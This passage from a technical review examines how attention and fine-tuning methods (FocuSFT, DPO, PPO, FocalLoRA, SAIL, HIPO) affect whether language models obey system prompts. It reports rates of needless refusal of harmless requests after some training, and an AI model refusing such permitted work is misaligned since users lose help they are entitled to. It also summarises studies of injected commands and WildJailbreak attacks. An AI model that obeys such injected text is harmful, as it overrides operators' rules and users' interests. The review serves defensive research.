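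Stronger boosts eventually make the model's text incoherent. Raising GUIDE's bonus from 2 to 5 cut Gemma 2 2B's rate of French summaries from 60% to 0.2%. Incoherent text can also be mistaken for obedience. When Zeng and colleagues raised the factor on the system's values from 2.75 to 4.5, the score for resisting hijacking rose from 38% to 87%, while accuracy at extracting information from a text fell from 41% to 19%. They attribute such gains in safety to incoherent replies, which carry out no instructions, including the attacker's.

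Attention steering is also slow because it needs the full table of attention weights at every step, which fast attention software never builds. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, generating a token took 10.3 milliseconds without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with attention steering.

### Why a successful boost doesn't identify the cause

If steering attention toward the system prompt makes a model obey it, that doesn't show that the model was giving it too little attention before. In the five-token example, the system prompt already had the larger share of the head's attention, but the head's output still favored French because of a problem in the values. Tripling the system prompt's weight compensated for that problem and reversed the outcome.

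V-Steer makes the same point with real models. It leaves the rule for computing attention unchanged but scales the copied content, and this raises obedience more than attention steering does. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also raised obedience, by adding a vector to the residual stream. If several different interventions can fix a failure, the success of one doesn't show what caused it.

Some evidence does suggest that attention affects obedience. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the model was about to write "Je" despite a rule to use English, and its attention was concentrated on the user's demand, especially in later layers. But this was a single prompt, and the model could have attended to the user's words because earlier computation had already favored following them.

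A sharper test would raise attention only to the level the same heads have when the model obeys. If that small correction were enough to make the model obey, low attention would be a likely cause of the disobedience. The boosts in these experiments were much larger, often multiplying weights by 3 to 100. Another useful test would be to lower attention to the system prompt in a model that normally obeys and see whether it starts to disobey in the same way.

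## How does ordinary fine-tuning change where a model attends?

Unlike attention steering, training changes a model's parameters, so it can change where the model attends in every later conversation. A few methods, such as HIPO and FocalLoRA, train models specifically to obey the system prompt. Most fine-tuning has other aims, such as teaching a pretrained model to chat, to use long documents or to give answers that people prefer.

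Studies of ordinary fine-tuning have mostly examined how models use documents or user text. The result closest to system prompts, from work on a method called FocuSFT, covers attention to system and user prompts together.

### From the loss to the attention scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads an example conversation and computes a probability for each token of the assistant's reply. The loss is low if these probabilities are high:

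$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Fine-tuning usually sums the loss over only the reply. It computes the gradient, which gives how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Attention weights aren't parameters. The model computes them afresh for each text, so training can change them only through the query and key matrices, or through earlier layers that supply those matrices with their input. Let $g_t$ be the direction in which a head's output at position $t$ would have to move to lower the loss fastest. Then $u_j = g_t \cdot v_j$ is how much the value vector of token $j$ helps, and the training signal on that token's attention score is

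$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t,j}} = \alpha_{t,j}\,(u_j - \bar{u}_t), \qquad \bar{u}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, u_i$$

A token's attention score rises if the token helps more than the head's current weighted average, and falls if it helps less. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) proves this for softmax attention and conjectures that other mechanisms for routing content follow the same pattern. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the rule has the same form as an update in reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than average.

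In the five-token example with "Speak English" and "Use French", suppose that the training example's reply begins with "I". The weighted average push toward "I" is then −0.2. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every token, the signals are:

| Token | Attention weight | Push toward "I" | Advantage over average | Signal on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| English | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
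| Use | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.3 | −2 | −1.8 | −0.54 |
| assistant marker | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

If a training step changed the scores by these amounts, the system prompt's share of attention would rise from 0.5 to 0.66. If the reply had begun with "Je", each change would have the opposite sign and the share would fall to 0.33. The loss contains no term for roles, so whether the system prompt gains or loses attention depends on the training examples.

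In practice, training can't adjust the scores for one text alone. The signal passes on to the query:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,(u_j - \bar{u}_t)\, k_j$$

Fine-tuning moves the query and the keys of helpful tokens closer together, and moves the query and the keys of harmful tokens further apart. The model uses the same query matrix for all texts, so similar residual vectors in other conversations will also produce shifted queries. A training example about French can therefore change attention in a conversation about something else.

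Training can also lower the loss without changing where the model attends, for instance by changing the value matrix so that attending to "French" raises the probability of "Je" by less. Better answers after fine-tuning therefore don't prove that attention has shifted.

### Little attention, little gradient

The attention weight is a factor in the signal on each score. If "English" had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.4 and the same advantage over the average, the signal on its score would be 400 times weaker. The same is true of the signal on its value vector, which adds up contributions from all later positions:

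$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{t \ge j} \alpha_{t,j}\, g_t$$

When an attention head gives almost no weight to a useful token in a training example, it learns very little from that example about attending to the token. This problem is worse in long texts, where attention is spread across more tokens.

Heads also learn slowly when an attention weight is close to one. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives the derivative of an attention weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score as $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.001 at a weight of 0.999. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the user's demand is therefore hard to shift, even when the reply in the training example follows the system prompt.

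A weak signal can still have an effect over many examples. The same query and key matrices are also used in short conversations, where the system prompt gets a larger share of the attention, and what a head learns from these may carry over to long conversations. Optimizers such as Adam enlarge the steps for parameters with small gradients, but they scale each matrix entry, not each token, so an ignored token still contributes little to the direction of the step.

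Attention sinks receive much of the training gradient. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens. In models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large. Most of the excess came through the token's key and especially its value. Its query received no gradient because the first token can attend only to itself.

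Most of this excess gradient stays within the attention block, because the first token's residual vector is usually very long and the normalization step before each block weakens the gradient roughly in proportion to that length. When Chen and colleagues trained models with a weaker gradient on the value path, the sinks remained but the vectors became much shorter, which supports their view that the long vectors develop to dampen the gradient. In a system prompt, the strongest training signal near the start of the context may therefore go to a marker that precedes the instructions and contains no rule.

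### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Fine-tuning starts from attention patterns formed in pretraining, as Xiang's Pythia checkpoints show. An early study, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of these patterns in place. It compared Meta's original LLaMA models with two models fine-tuned from them. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and replies, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

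For each sentence, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and computed how far the distributions of two models, $A$ and $B$, were apart:

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big[ D_{KL}(A_i \,\|\, B_i) + D_{KL}(B_i \,\|\, A_i) \big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the attention from word $i$ to the other words, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. (The paper's name for $D$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, normally refers to a different formula.) The baseline was the distance between two versions of Vicuna 13B whose training differed only in small details.

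On plain sentences, Vicuna 13B was the only fine-tuned model whose attention differed from that of its original LLaMA model by more than the yardstick. The difference in attention between the 7B and 13B models exceeded the yardstick in all three families, so size affected attention more than fine-tuning did.

Putting an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before a sentence changed attention within the sentence in all the models, most of all in the early layers. In the deeper layers, which are closer to the output, the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in the fine-tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Putting five random words before the sentence didn't produce this pattern. Fine-tuning had apparently made the deep layers more sensitive to instructions.

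Gao and colleagues left the instruction out of the measurement and rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to one. Their result therefore shows that an instruction changed how the models read the sentence after it, but not that the instruction received more attention. The researchers also didn't check whether the models followed the instruction, and they didn't test system prompts.

### Chat templates and the user's text

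Fine-tuning on conversations can reduce attention to text in a particular role. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, gave eight open models a needle-in-a-haystack test and measured the share of key words each recalled. The chat models recalled less when the text was inside their chat template than when it had no role markers. Recall fell from 95.8% to 92.1% in Llama 2 13B, and the largest drop was from 99% to 85%. The models could still find the hidden sentence, but they were less likely to use it when the template was present.

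The researchers measured attention just before the first word of the answer, using the head in layer 15 that attended most to the user's text without the template. With the template, attention to the user's text fell in every model, and attention to the assistant's text, a short opening for the answer, rose. Because they chose the head for its high attention without the template, some fall was likely whatever the template did. Lower attention also did not always come with worse recall, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 attended less to the user's text at lengths where their recall was still perfect.

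Increasing attention to the user's text in one head per layer raised Llama 2 13B's recall to 93.8%, recovering less than half of the loss. The same change lowered the score on questions that also required arithmetic from 46.2 to 45.8. The shift in attention in these heads therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training examples that a model can answer from memory. If the user's text adds nothing to the prediction, its tokens have no advantage over the average and training has no reason to raise their scores. To find the examples that do depend on the user's text, they scored each reply $Y$ by

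$$\frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \max_h \sum_{j \in U} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

where $U$ is the set of user tokens and $h$ runs over the heads of one middle layer. For each reply token, this takes the head that attends most to the user's text. They added a special indicator token to every instruction with a score above 0.6, fine-tuned pretrained models on the result, and then included the indicator in all test prompts. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

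| Training data | Instructions with indicator | Needle recall, ordinary | Needle recall, indicator | General quality (of 10), ordinary | General quality, indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10% | 33.8% | 70.1% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 18% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 23% | 73.8% | 92.5% | 5.78 | 6.23 |

The indicator improved scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 0.2 to 2.9 points across all nine combinations of model and training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the indicator makes the model attend more to the user's text, but they infer this from its improved answers. Their explanation is plausible because they chose the examples by attention, though the indicator may also have taught the model other features of those examples, such as their style.

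These results concern the user's text, and more attention to it could even be a disadvantage if the user contradicts the system prompt. A similar bias could affect system prompts if most training conversations have a generic prompt that doesn't help predict the reply, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Long and short training examples

In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a Llama 3 8B model on different data. Further pretraining had already adapted the model to contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Their most detailed analysis compares fine-tuning on about a billion tokens of UltraChat, a set of short conversations, with fine-tuning on about a billion tokens of ChatQA2, a set with long contexts.

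The retrieval score measures attention with the copying test that identifies retrieval heads. The overall score was 15.39 after training on the short set and about 10% higher, 16.94, after training on the long one. Of the heads that scored above 0.1, 35 scored higher after training on the long set and 11 after training on the short set. Mostly the same heads were active in both models, so the training mainly changed how well existing retrieval heads worked.

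Behavior changed too, even on short tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model with short training solved 54.7% and the one with long training solved 68.8%. The researchers then swapped only the attention matrices between the two models. The short-trained model solved 67.8% with the long-trained model's attention, which closed nearly the whole gap. But the long-trained model still solved 65.2% with the short-trained model's attention, so its MLPs must also have improved, or at least made up for weaker attention.

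The swap included the value and output matrices as well as the queries and keys, so it can't distinguish a change in where heads attend from a change in what they copy. The training sets also differ in ways other than length. The model solved 62.5% of the math problems after training on Tulu v2, another short set, and 59.4% after training on LongMIT, a long one.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the model on texts that contradicted facts it had memorized. Fine-tuning on long examples made the model favor the text, while short examples made it favor its memory. Mixing the two lengths reduced both biases. A preference for the context might help a model follow a system prompt, but it would apply equally to whatever the user wrote.

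### FocuSFT's two training loops

FocuSFT aims to break the cycle in which a token with little attention also gets little gradient. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSFT*, argue that standard fine-tuning on long texts teaches a model to repeat its own poor distribution of attention, because the loss comes from a forward pass in which sinks and favored positions take most of the weight. Their method adapts the model to each example before learning from it:

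1. Add small temporary matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the MLPs in the top 35% of the layers. At first they have no effect.
2. Take two large gradient steps on the example's reply, changing only the adapters.
3. Compute the loss on the same reply with the adapters in place, and use it to update the model itself.
4. Discard the adapters and go on to the next examples.

With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\phi$ for the adapters and $\eta$ for the size of the inner steps, the inner loop is

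$$\phi^{(k+1)} = \phi^{(k)} - \eta\, \nabla_{\phi} L(\theta, \phi^{(k)}), \qquad k = 0, 1$$

and the outer loop updates $\theta$ using the gradient of $L(\theta, \phi^{(2)})$, treating the adapters as fixed. The adapters don't touch the query and key matrices, but they change the vectors that later layers turn into queries and keys, and so redirect attention indirectly. They have already learned from the reply that they then help to predict, so they might memorize it instead of making better use of the context. Pei and colleagues found that a third inner step made results much worse, and they blame this kind of overfitting.

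The second change is to the causal mask. During training, context tokens can attend to one another in both directions, while reply tokens still attend only to earlier tokens. The first token is then no longer the only one that every other token can attend to, which removes one reason for an attention sink to form there.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 conversations in which a model uses tools, each cut to at most 4,096 tokens. They then measured where the reply tokens of one such conversation attended, averaged over all 28 layers:

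| Text | Standard fine-tuning | FocuSFT |
|---|---|---|
| First five tokens (the sink) | 30.1% | 0.06% |
| System and user prompts | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Tool output | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Everything else | about 56% | about 59% |

The last row presumably consists mostly of the assistant's own text. Attention to the system and user prompts almost quadrupled, the clearest such increase from training without a special objective for system prompts. The figures don't separate the two prompts, however, and they depend on how one treats the sink. If the first five tokens counted as part of the system prompt, the combined share would have fallen from 37% to 27%. The measurement for FocuSFT also used the two-way mask from training, so it doesn't describe the model in ordinary use.

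Behavior improved as well. BABILong hides facts in long stories and asks questions that may require combining them. Pei and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Training | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 33.2% |
| Two-way mask only | 65.4% | 33.0% |
| Two loops only | 82.4% | 39.0% |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4% | 42.8% |

They credit the two-way mask with removing the sink. If so, removing the sink didn't help by itself, because the mask alone lowered accuracy on the shorter stories and made no difference on the longer ones. Most of the gain came from the two loops. This fits the earlier point that a sink passes on little content, so freeing attention from it doesn't necessarily improve the output.

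The gains also appeared at eight times the training length. FocuSFT took 1.71 times as long to train but adds no overhead when the finished model is in use. All the tests measured whether the model could use information, not whether it obeyed a system prompt.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on judgments of its replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ be the changes in their log-probabilities since the start of training. The loss for a pair is

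$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Both methods act on the probabilities of output tokens, so their gradients reach attention by the same route as in supervised fine-tuning.

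Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OI-Bench*, compared Qwen3 8B's attention before and after training it to resist commands inserted into multiple-choice questions. Each command appeared as a fifth answer option. One version threatened a score of zero on the whole exam for choosing any other option. They trained the model with DPO, on about 7,300 preferred replies and as many rejected ones, and separately with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. For PPO, another language model gave the highest reward to replies that recognized and rejected the trick.

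Liou and colleagues computed an attention norm for each option in every head just before the answer, a measure similar to the weight-times-content lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues. In the original model, several heads in the deep layers had a much larger norm for the injected option than for the average real answer. Both kinds of training reduced this difference, PPO fairly evenly across the deep layers and DPO more sharply in certain heads. The change is shown in heatmaps, without an overall figure. The injected option is much longer than a typical answer, which may explain some of the original difference but not why it shrank.

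Resistance improved modestly on questions that weren't in the training data. The injected option turned correct answers into wrong ones 18.3% of the time before training, 15.4% after DPO and 14.3% after PPO. On a tool-selection test, the rates were 13.0%, 8.7% and 4.7%. Adding a warning to the original model's prompt raised the rate on the multiple-choice questions to 31.3%. Training moved attention and behavior in the same direction, but the study didn't test whether one caused the other. The commands were part of the question, so the model learned to ignore a certain kind of text rather than to rank the system prompt above the user.

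Training may also change which kinds of text a model relies on. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They used AUC to measure how well features of a text, such as its length, predicted whether the model would base its answer on that text. They didn't measure attention weights.

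Supervised fine-tuning made all the models more likely to use a text if it was short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. (The abstract says long texts, but the results show the opposite.) DPO largely reversed these preferences in Llama 3.2 1B, but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B. The two models had different DPO data. In the 8B model's data, word overlap with the question was noticeably higher for preferred replies (0.192) than for rejected ones (0.161). In the 1B model's data, the figures were 0.158 and 0.150. Reinforcement learning mostly continued the changes that DPO had made.

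These changes didn't come with better answers. On two of the three tests, the 1B model's accuracy stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout. The texts contained facts or evidence rather than rules. But system prompts are often long and share few words with the user's question, so if the same preferences apply to rules, ordinary fine-tuning could make a model less likely to use those in its system prompt.

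Training can improve a model's use of context without making it use new attention heads. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B in nine ways and tested it on prompts that contradicted facts it had learned. Before training, 55.8% of the answers that matched either the prompt or the learned fact followed the prompt. Averaged over four runs each, DPO raised this share by 9.2 percentage points, and supervised training with many such conflicts raised it by 6.3. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%.

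Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to ordinary questions produced an average gain of only 0.6 points. A shortage of answers from the prompt is unlikely to explain this small gain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so Gupta and Gupta first used supervised training to make answers from the prompt more common, but reinforcement learning then added only 0.1 points.

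To see what training had changed inside the model, the researchers switched off each of its 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for these conflicts. In every trained model they examined, at least seven of the eight were the same as before training. None of these heads was among the top eight for recalling facts from memory, so the overlap wasn't just due to some heads mattering for every task.

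Gupta and Gupta also found a direction in the original model's residual stream that separated answers based on the prompt from answers based on memory. Adding it to the original model produced 35% of DPO's gain without any training, and subtracting it from the DPO model removed most of the gain. They didn't measure attention weights, so the eight heads may attend more to the prompt after training, or copy more from it at the same weight, or later layers may respond more strongly to the heads' output.

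## Can training for obedience shift attention toward the system prompt?

Ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically train a model to favor the system prompt. Researchers have tried to do this in two ways. Some add a term to the loss that rewards attention to the system prompt. Others reward replies that obey it, without targeting attention directly. Rewarding obedience can work well, but it may not require much of a shift in attention. After training with HIPO, one small model's compliance with the system prompt when instructions conflicted rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of its attention on the system prompt rose by half a percentage point.

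### Finding heads that react to a conflict

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, observed that attention patterns differ substantially between ordinary prompts and prompts in which the user contradicts the system. Their method, FocalLoRA, trains only the heads whose patterns change most. Their code includes a pair of prompts about the greenhouse effect. The system prompt allows only English in both, but in one the user also demands French. An example command in the code selects ten heads, about 1% of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B.

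Some of the same researchers give a full formula for such a selection in a related method, SAIL. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, compare a head's table of attention weights on an ordinary prompt, $A$, with its table on a conflicting prompt, $A'$:

$$\Delta_{\text{size}} = \lVert A' - A \rVert_1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \cos(A', A)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{distribution}} = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \big[ D_{KL}(A'_t \,\|\, A_t) + D_{KL}(A_t \,\|\, A'_t) \big]$$

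Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $A_t$ is the row of attention weights at position $t$. The researchers average each measure over many pairs of prompts, rescale it across heads, and add the three measures using fixed coefficients.

In the five-token example with "Speak English" and "Use French", the weights at the last position are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the weights would be 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 if the user had written "Use English" instead. For this row alone, the three measures are 0.2, 0.03 and 0.03.

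All three measures stay the same if the two prompts are swapped, so a head that attends more to the system prompt during a conflict gets the same score as one that attends less to it. The user's words also differ between the two prompts, so a head may score highly because it responds to the word "French" rather than to the contradiction. Comparing two differently worded requests that both agree with the system prompt would help separate these effects.

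The high-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Wan and colleagues conclude that the conflict is resolved in these layers. But Zeng's probes could predict the outcome in Llama 3.1 8B by about layer 10, so earlier layers may largely determine the outcome, with the later heads responding to it.

### A loss that rewards attention

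According to a poster by Shi and colleagues, FocalLoRA changes only the query and key weights of the chosen heads. It uses LoRA, which keeps each original matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 1.5 million parameters were trainable, or 0.0188% of the total. A "system-focus loss" pushes the heads to attend more to system tokens.

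A simple loss with this aim is $-\ln \pi$, where $\pi$ is the head's system share. It is zero when all the attention goes to the system prompt and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The training signal on the attention score of token $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} \alpha_j\,\dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi} & \text{for system tokens} \\[2ex] -\alpha_j & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

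The table compares this with the signal from ordinary fine-tuning on a reply that begins with "I", again for the five-token example.

| Token | Signal from the reply | Signal from the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Use | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| French | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| assistant marker | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The attention loss has one advantage. Its signals on the system tokens add up to $1 - \pi$, so they are strongest when the head puts almost no attention on the system prompt, which is when the signal from a reply is weakest.

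The attention loss doesn't depend on which system tokens are useful. Its gradient pushes up each system token's attention score in proportion to the token's current weight. If an attention sink inside the system prompt holds nine tenths of the attention on the prompt, it gets nine tenths of that push, and the loss can fall a long way before attention to the rule itself increases much.

More attention to the system prompt may also fail to change the reply, because the value vectors do not change. In the example, the value copied from "French" has twice the effect of the value copied from "English". If the attention weights within each group keep their proportions, the head favors "Je" until the system share passes 0.6. A rise from 0.5 to 0.58 would lower the attention loss, but the head would still favor "Je".

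Shi and colleagues report that FocalLoRA improved the Llama model's compliance with system instructions by 35.52% on a benchmark they built to measure it.

SAIL uses attention differently. It trains the layers that contain the high-scoring heads, but nothing in its loss rewards attention to the system prompt. The loss is a version of DPO in which each token of a reply has a weight:

$$c_t = \frac{\sum_{h \in F} \sum_{j<t} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}}{\sum_{h} \sum_{j<t} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}}$$

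$F$ is the set of chosen heads, and the sum in the denominator runs over all heads. Wan and colleagues intend the weight to give more credit to tokens on which the chosen heads have more influence. But each head's attention adds up to one, so if the sums cover the whole context, every head contributes one minus its attention to the current token, and $c_t$ hardly varies. With 50 chosen heads out of 1,000, $c_t$ would be about 0.05 nearly everywhere. If the sums cover only the reply, $c_t$ reflects attention to the model's own earlier words.

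Wan and colleagues tested SAIL on groups of cooperating models that answered exam questions. A language model rated how well they kept to their assigned roles, from 1 to 5, and the rating rose in 31 of 32 combinations of model, group design and exam. On medical questions, the rating of one group built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.03 to 3.69, and its accuracy from 29.2% to 34.8%. Training randomly chosen layers instead gave 3.30 and 31.3%, about two fifths of the gain, so choosing layers by their attention patterns helped.

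Wan and colleagues used the same criteria for staying in role to build the training data and to rate the results, which may make SAIL look more effective than it is. SAIL also trains the value and output matrices, so training could have changed what the heads copy instead of where they attend. The researchers report no attention measurements after training.

### Obedience as a constraint

HIPO's loss contains no attention term. Chen and colleagues treat obedience as a condition that the model must meet before training tries to please the user. The rewards are the compliance and user scores from their split-softmax test, $r_{\text{sys}}$ and $r_{\text{user}}$, which a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigns separately. Training then has to solve

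$$\max_\theta J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) \ge \tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_{\text{user}}$ and $J_{\text{sys}}$ are the expected scores, and $\tau$ is the required level of compliance. $J_{\text{user}}$ also includes a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

To turn the condition into something gradients can work on, HIPO uses a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on compliance:

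$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) - \tau\big)$$

Training changes $\theta$ to raise this quantity and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $J_{\text{sys}} - \tau$, which gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\bar{r}_{\text{sys}} - \tau)\big)$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\text{sys}}$ is the average compliance of recent replies. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.7, $\eta$ to 0.07 and the initial $\lambda$ to 2. If average compliance is 0.55, $\lambda$ rises by about 0.01 per step. Once average compliance stays above 0.7, $\lambda$ falls, and training focuses on the user again. In their run, $\lambda$ rose early and then decayed to zero.

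For each prompt, the model writes four replies. HIPO standardizes the two scores within this group, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and combines them into an advantage:

$$A = A_{\text{user}} + \lambda A_{\text{sys}}$$

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and replies with a negative one become less likely. Take a system prompt that says "Answer in English" and a user who asks the model to introduce itself in French, and suppose the judge gives these scores (invented for the example):

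| Reply | Compliance | User score | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction in French | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.41 | −0.59 |
| Introduction in English | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Refusal in English | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.41 | 0.59 |
| Short greeting in French | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.00 |

Training favors the full French introduction when $\lambda$ is 0 and the English one when $\lambda$ is 2. In the second case, the refusal ranks a distant second because it helps the user so little. HIPO standardizes the two scores separately, so $\lambda$ weights the standardized scores rather than the raw ones, and the update only approximately follows the Lagrangian.

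The threshold is looser than the word "constraint" suggests, because it applies to the average over all prompts. Perfect replies to some prompts can make up for poor replies to others. The judge starts from 1 and typically subtracts 0.5 for a major violation, so the average can be 0.7 even when 60% of replies contain a major violation, if the rest are flawless.

### Compliance, and the retest of FocalLoRA

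Chen and colleagues trained five models on 1,800 pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of which conflicted with each other, and tested them on the same 200 pairs used to test split-softmax. These are the compliance scores on the conflicting test pairs. "Compliance only" means reinforcement learning that ignored the user score.

| Model | Original | Supervised | DPO | FocalLoRA | Compliance only | HIPO |
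|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

HIPO reached or nearly reached the threshold in every model and also served users much better. On the same pairs, Qwen3-1.7B's user score rose from 0.26 to 0.47 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.27 to 0.72. Rewarding compliance alone produced more compliance, but Llama's user score fell from 0.35 to 0.21. For Qwen3-4B, the 95% confidence intervals before and after HIPO overlap, so that gain is less certain than the others.

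DeepSeek supplied both the training rewards and the main test scores, so the models might have learned what DeepSeek in particular scores highly. Qwen3-1.7B also improved under other judges, though. Over all 200 pairs, HIPO raised its compliance score from 0.30 to 0.49 with Claude as the judge and from 0.53 to 0.69 with GPT-4o. Claude scored supervised training slightly higher than HIPO, at 0.53.

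FocalLoRA scored below the original model in all five cases. The largest drop, from 0.61 to 0.52 in Llama 3.2 3B, is well outside the margin of error. The smallest, in Qwen3-1.7B, is only 0.01. These results are hard to reconcile with the 35.52% gain that Shi and colleagues report, but the tests had little in common. HIPO's test pairs come from SystemCheck, a collection of chatbot instructions, often long and covering many matters at once. The models also differed, and a rival team ran the comparison, perhaps with settings that didn't suit FocalLoRA.

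FocalLoRA cut Llama's user score from 0.39 to 0.21 and Phi-3's from 0.43 to 0.18 even when the user and the system prompt agreed. Damage to the models' general ability to answer could explain this better than a failure to rank instructions. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether FocalLoRA had raised the system share in their retest. The models may have attended more to the system prompt without obeying it, or the training may not have shifted their attention at all. We can't tell which happened from the compliance scores, and the two possibilities have opposite implications for the attention account.

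Another of their tests comes closer to measuring influence because it compares replies with and without a safety-oriented system prompt. The table shows how often harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised attacks, succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests when given the safety prompt.

| Training | Attacks succeed, no safety prompt | Attacks succeed, safety prompt | Difference | Harmless requests refused |
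|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% | 18 points | 8% |
| Supervised | 57% | 33% | 24 points | 28% |
| DPO | 45% | 28% | 17 points | 8% |
| FocalLoRA | 46% | 30% | 16 points | 7% |
| HIPO | 42% | 23% | 20 points | 9% |

HIPO had the lowest rate of successful attacks with the safety prompt, but most of its lead over the original model was also present without the prompt. The difference the prompt made grew only from 18 to 20 points, and on a set of jailbreaks written by people, it shrank from 9 points to 6. The safety prompt had the most influence after supervised training, but that training also led to many needless refusals. Better behavior under a system prompt therefore doesn't always mean that the prompt has gained influence.

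### Half a percentage point of attention

Chen and colleagues then compared attention on 200 test prompts in Qwen3-1.7B before and after HIPO. They took the attention weights at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, they kept only the heads with the longest average attention distance and averaged their weights.

| Measure | Original | HIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the system prompt | 82.22% | 82.72% |
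| Attention to the user's message | 9.91% | 9.51% |
| Attention to the farthest fifth of the prompt | 63.62% | 64.18% |
| Attention to the nearest fifth of the prompt | 20.83% | 20.34% |

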